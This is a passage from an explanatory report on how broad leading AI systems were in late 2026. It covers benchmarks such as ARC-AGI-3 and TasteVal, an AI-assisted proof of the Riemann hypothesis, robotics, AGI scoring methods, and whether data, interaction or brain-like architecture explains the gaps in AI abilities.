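Other teams have built workspaces. In a 2021 design by Anirudh Goyal and colleagues, specialised modules compete to write into a small shared memory, which then sends its contents back to all of them. It did better than ordinary attention on several small tasks, such as answering questions about how coloured shapes relate. In 2024, Benjamin Devillers, Léopold Maytié and Rufin VanRullen connected a vision module and a text module through a workspace. They trained it partly on unmatched data, by translating a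 picture into the text format and back and penalising any difference from the original. It needed four to seven times fewer matched examples than a system trained only on matched examples. In related work, a simulated robot that had learned a task from a list of object positions could do it from images without further training.

These advantages matter when matched data are scarce, as they often are for touch or movement. But the workspace experiments used simple shapes and small networks, and nobody has shown that this design beats an ordinary transformer of equal size across many tasks. Ordinary transformers are also hard to beat because they already develop specialised units and something like a workspace during training.

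## How broad are today's AI systems, and what explains their gaps?

The leading AI systems of late 2026 have very uneven abilities. They are strongest in mathematics, where they now solve problems that no one had been able to solve, and weakest at things people do without effort, such as remembering what happened last week or tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Mathematics and research

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, proposed in 1859, strictly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean endorsed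 the proof the next day. Alpöge steered the search from an easier setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

No one has yet produced a version of the proof that people can follow. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the proof marks the beginning of superintelligence. The proof goes beyond what any mathematician had managed alone, but it shows depth in one domain and is little evidence of breadth. A person also chose the problem and guided the work.

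Choosing what to work on is part of what researchers call *research taste*, along with designing experiments and interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested only the design and interpretation. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments, and took the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. They then compared how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score:

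compute multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. With only eight problems, the uncertainty is large (the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37), so the lead over the best expert could be small. The best models have also become much quicker at reaching a good result without a similar jump in how good the result is. Their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have kept doubling at the old rate of once every 14.6 months.

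Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, checkable results. Models look weaker when they have to decide what is worth studying. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that people in the same fields went on to do, and the agents fell well short. The weakness it found was slightly different, because the agents often identified the directions a field was taking but not the concrete approaches people then tried.

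Matching what people did is a questionable measure of taste, because a good idea that nobody had counts as a miss. The alternative is to ask experts which proposals they prefer, but experts don't always agree. For a benchmark of AI safety proposals, Anthropic estimated that human researchers would agree with the preferred answers only 77 per cent of the time. So the evidence that models have poor taste in questions is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence that they can prove theorems.

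### Games without instructions

By July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Yet it did badly on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that ARC Prize uses to measure skill at learning, even though ordinary people can solve every one of them.

An ARC-AGI-3 game consists of a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a few permitted actions. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model scores 100 per cent only if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as people who are also seeing the game for the first time. When the test came out in March, the best verified score was 0.51 per cent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 7.78 per cent.

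OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to memory. The official *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back, did not keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that compressed the history when it got too long. The same model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

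Newer models have improved even in the official harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of December:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that retains the model's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The reason for the gap between the columns is disputed. In September, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent under one setup and 99.9 per cent under the other. Constantin (2026) credited the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But a harness that only preserves a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the game. Human players also remember their thoughts between moves, and even a clever player would do badly without that memory. The better explanation is that the model could already work out the rules but needed a way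 to remember them.

Constantin's objection is stronger against harnesses that also tell a model how to think. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored about 99 per cent on the public games. The engineers supplied that method, so they deserve some of the credit. By September, though, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra was writing game rules in a logical shorthand it had devised itself. The model played very well whether or not its reasoning was retained, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

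These games have few kinds of objects, and no object is hidden behind another, so they do not test everything Chollet means by learning. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. Still, the basic weakness that the games were supposed to show in this kind of AI lasted about eight months.

### Seeing and finding the way

Claude Fable 5.2 also leads a ranking of models that build interactive three-dimensional scenes. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), it had 1,271 points on 55 tasks in November, 67 more than the next model. The points come from comparing models with one another, so we can't use them to judge whether a human designer would do better.

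Older tests did compare models with people. In 2024 Jihan Yang, Saining Xie and colleagues used videos of building interiors to ask questions such as how far apart two pieces of furniture were, or which way to turn to reach a door. People averaged 79 per cent and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 45 per cent. The model was almost as good as people at estimating sizes and distances, but much worse at questions about layout. That was several generations of models ago, so we can infer little from it about how Gemini 4 would do, but it does show where the older models had difficulty. They could recognise a sofa and estimate its length, but they had trouble combining many separate views into one map.

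Driverless cars are a better example of real-world navigation, and they can be compared with human drivers. In 2025 researchers at Waymo reported that, over 56.7 million miles, the company's cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Those are the company's own figures, but the difference is large. The cars use lasers, radar, cameras and detailed maps that the company prepares in advance. They can only drive, whereas a human driver can also find their way around a friend's house.

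### Robots in other people's homes

Handling things in an ordinary home is harder, because every home has different cupboards and people leave different things on the floor. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data. Wheeled robots with two arms put dishes in the sink, put clothes away and tidied beds. They also made mistakes that would baffle a person, such as repeatedly opening and closing the same drawer, and they could not work some unfamiliar handles. The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the robots did nearly as well in a new home as robots trained in that home.

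In a contest later that year, Stanford researchers set 50 household chores for a simulated robot, many of them several minutes long. The winning program scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished chores. People had already steered the same simulated robot through those chores by remote control to create the training data, so the robot's body was good enough for the work and the low score was due to the software.

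Both results are more than a year old, and today's robots are probably better. It is hard to judge how much better, because robotics companies mostly choose their own tasks and show videos of their successes.

### How an average can hide a zero

Given such a mixed record, a single score for generality is tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate one from their ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each is worth a tenth of the total:

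score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) ÷ 10

In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI" gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27 per cent and GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Later models would presumably score higher.

Take two imaginary systems. The *geometric mean* in the last column multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.

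| | Storing new memories | Each of the other nine abilities | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| System B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both systems average 90 per cent, but System B would make a good colleague, while System A would need the project explained again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case, which they compare to amnesia, so they publish the ten separate scores as well as the total.

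The geometric mean exposes the zero but overreacts to it, since it rates System A no higher than a system that can do nothing at all. Jaffe and Sherburn use a geometric mean to combine scores from different tasks, and avoid this problem by counting a zero as 0.01. System A would then get:

(1⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 0.63

That figure is more sensible, but it depends on the choice of 0.01. With 0.001 it would be 0.50. How much a lack of memory should count against excellent mathematics depends on what the system is for, so no formula can give the answer.

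Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing a profile of abilities instead of a total score. For each ability, they would use their sample of adults to show where a system falls in the human range, on tasks it cannot have seen in training. This also makes the scores easier to interpret, since "better than 80 per cent of adults at this" is more informative than a score of 80 per cent on a test whose difficulty somebody had to choose.

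Any such test will quickly become outdated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, finds that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that questions from widely used tests have leaked into training data. The report recommends tests with new questions every month and others that outsiders keep secret.

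### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Chen and colleagues, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way. Their evidence included a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which participants held short typed conversations with a person and a machine at once. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Chen and colleagues also cited AI systems' medals in the mathematics olympiad and their help with real research. Results from late 2026 have since strengthened the case.

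They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, because people make mistakes, or mastery of everything, because no single person has that. They also argue that it doesn't require a working body, because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

The Hawking example shows that someone can be intelligent without being able to move, but not that a general system can ignore movement and space. Hawking had a healthy body for his first two decades and could always see, plan a route and remember his friends. He is therefore a better comparison for a model that lacks hands than for one that lacks lasting memory.

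Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that approximating intelligent behaviour statistically is not general intelligence. That reply was more persuasive when models failed at unfamiliar games. If a system works out the rules of a new game in fewer moves than most people need, it can't be relying on the statistics of that game, which it has never seen. A sceptic can still suspect that some more unusual situation would defeat the system, but then has to describe that situation.

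Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, has called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" fairly describes all three leading models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users found faults in GPT-6.2 Astra the same week it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

Chen and colleagues are probably right by now if human-level general intelligence means doing intellectual tasks that can be completed on a screen within days. But if it means learning and performing about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as people can, the claim still fails in at least two places. An ordinary adult can keep getting better at a new job for months and can cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. The published evidence doesn't show that any one system can do either of these as well.

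### Three explanations and what they predict

Why are machines so good at proofs and so poor at kitchens? People who study the gaps mostly blame one of three things.

| What is missing | What should close the gap | What would count against the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | More recordings of the right kind, with the same design of network | A gap that stays open although recordings are plentiful |
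| Interaction with the world | Letting the system act and learn from the results | Systems that only study recordings catch up with people |
| Brain-like architecture | Features such as spikes, local learning rules and connections that keep changing | Ordinary networks close the gap without them |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and different gaps could have different explanations. The ARC-AGI-3 gap is already clear evidence against the architecture explanation, because it closed with ordinary networks, better training and software that retained the model's reasoning. Retaining reasoning doesn't make an architecture brain-like, since a notebook can do that too.

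Feedback seems to have mattered a lot in mathematics and programming, where software can check a model's attempts within seconds. Models are weaker at choosing research questions, where the answer may take years to arrive and experts disagree about it. This pattern fits the interaction explanation if "the world" can include software. It doesn't support the stronger view that the interaction must be physical.

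### Movement

The missing-data explanation seems most obvious for robots. The internet contains enormous amounts of text, but hardly anybody records the forces and joint angles used to load a dishwasher. If data are the problem, robots should improve steadily as companies collect more, and they do. The π0.5 robots coped better with new homes after training in more homes. In November 2025, the company Generalist AI reported similar steady improvement from a model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling.

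That number also causes trouble for the explanation. If a child spends 12 hours a day awake, the recordings correspond to:

270,000 hours ÷ 12 hours a day ÷ 365 days ≈ 62 years

A child learns to clear a table in far less than 62 years. The comparison is rough, because a child also has sensitive skin, very good hands and whatever evolution built in. Still, too few hours of experience can't be the only problem.

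A child has control over what happens next, which a recording doesn't allow. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness that pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked developed normally, but the ones in the baskets didn't stretch out their paws when a surface came towards them and failed to avoid an apparent drop. They recovered within days once they could move about freely.

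Something similar may hold for robots. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence let a model practise tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, and trained it on its successes and failures and on corrections from people. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots got more than twice as much done per hour and failed about half as often. The network stayed much the same. Practice helps with movement, as the interaction explanation predicts, and so do more recordings, and neither result needed spiking neurons or a model of the cerebellum.

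The architecture explanation could still be right here, because robots fall short and a more brain-like controller might learn faster. But so far it has less evidence behind it than the other two explanations.

### Memory that lasts

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Whatever a user tells it goes into its *context*, the text it can take into account at once, and is lost when the context is cleared. Engineers get round this by letting a model keep notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an AI agent that tries a few moves in a game, then writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The agent keeps these files when its context fills up. The system scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without changing any weights in response to the test games,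 using a compressed open model on one graphics card. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won a prize for a related method, which stores everything a model has seen and done and lets it search the record with code.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard large contexts and searchable files as ways of disguising a missing ability. That seems too harsh, because nobody says that people who use diaries are faking. But notes can't preserve every skill. In the 1950s Brenda Milner taught Henry Molaison, who had amnesia, to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. An AI agent with notes has the opposite problem. It can read that it has practised something forty times and be no more skilled than it was the first time, except to the extent that the skill can be written down in words or code. Notes can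 capture nearly all the skill needed for a puzzle game, but very little of what is needed to turn a stiff key.

Continuing to train the weights, the obvious remedy, tends to overwrite what a model has already learned. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned to add 2, it quickly lost the ability to add 1. Developers avoid this by mixing old examples with the new, but that takes a lot of computation if the old examples are most of the internet.

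This is the best case for the architecture explanation. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves the problem with two systems, a hippocampus that stores new events immediately and a cortex that learns them slowly as the hippocampus replays them. More data would not obviously help a network whose weights don't change, and interaction has no lasting benefit for a system that can't keep what it learns. But a system can use both a fast store and a slow one without copying the brain. For example, a model could work from files during the day and train on a selection of them at night, and still be an ordinary transformer.

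### Learning from few examples

By the age of 13 a child has probably heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and word fragments:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000 times as many

Overmann argues that the brain learns from single experiences and that current AI cannot, because it depends on backpropagation. His alternative stores information by switching connections on and off. It has classified handwritten digits, but it has not yet produced anything close to a language model, so we can't tell whether it would need less text than current models do.

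Whether current AI learns slowly also depends on which stage of learning one measures. Training a model from scratch takes a vast amount of data, but once trained, the best models can pick up a new game in fewer moves than most people. Perhaps the initial training should be compared with evolution as well as childhood, since a baby doesn't start from random connections as a model does. Fast learning after training gives little support to the architecture explanation, because it emerged in a randomly initialized network trained on a great deal of data.

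Researchers have also made ordinary networks learn from much less data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on roughly a thousand picture puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in the original ARC test, where people averaged 64 per cent in a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues. It scored 7 per cent on the harder second version. According to Faisal, another model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, had reached 35.69 per cent on that version by December 2026. These are narrow puzzles, and people still do better with less data. But transformers have been narrowing the gap, which would be surprising if the transformer were the obstacle.

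### Energy

Overmann's other complaint is that the brain runs on about 20 watts and the computers behind a language model on megawatts. The figures are right but the comparison is unfair, because those computers serve a great many people at once. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text question to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours:

0.24 watt-hours × 3,600 = 864 joules

864 joules ÷ 20 watts ≈ 43 seconds

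So answering the question took about as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds, and a person would need longer than that to write many of those answers. Google also said the energy per question had fallen 33-fold in a year because its software and chips had improved and it kept the chips busier. Agents that work on a problem for hours use far more energy.

A brain uses far less energy to learn than a large AI model uses in training. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 using 30.84 million chip-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts, or about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours at full power. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years, roughly a six-thousandth as much. However, a model can be copied any number of times after one training run, while every person has to grow up separately.

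Differences in architecture plausibly explain the gap in energy use. Neurons are inactive most of the time and store information in the same place where they use it, whereas today's chips spend much of their energy moving numbers to and from memory. Copying those two features might well save a great deal of power. That would make AI cheaper and could matter a lot for robots that carry their own batteries, but it would not by itself enable a system to do anything new.
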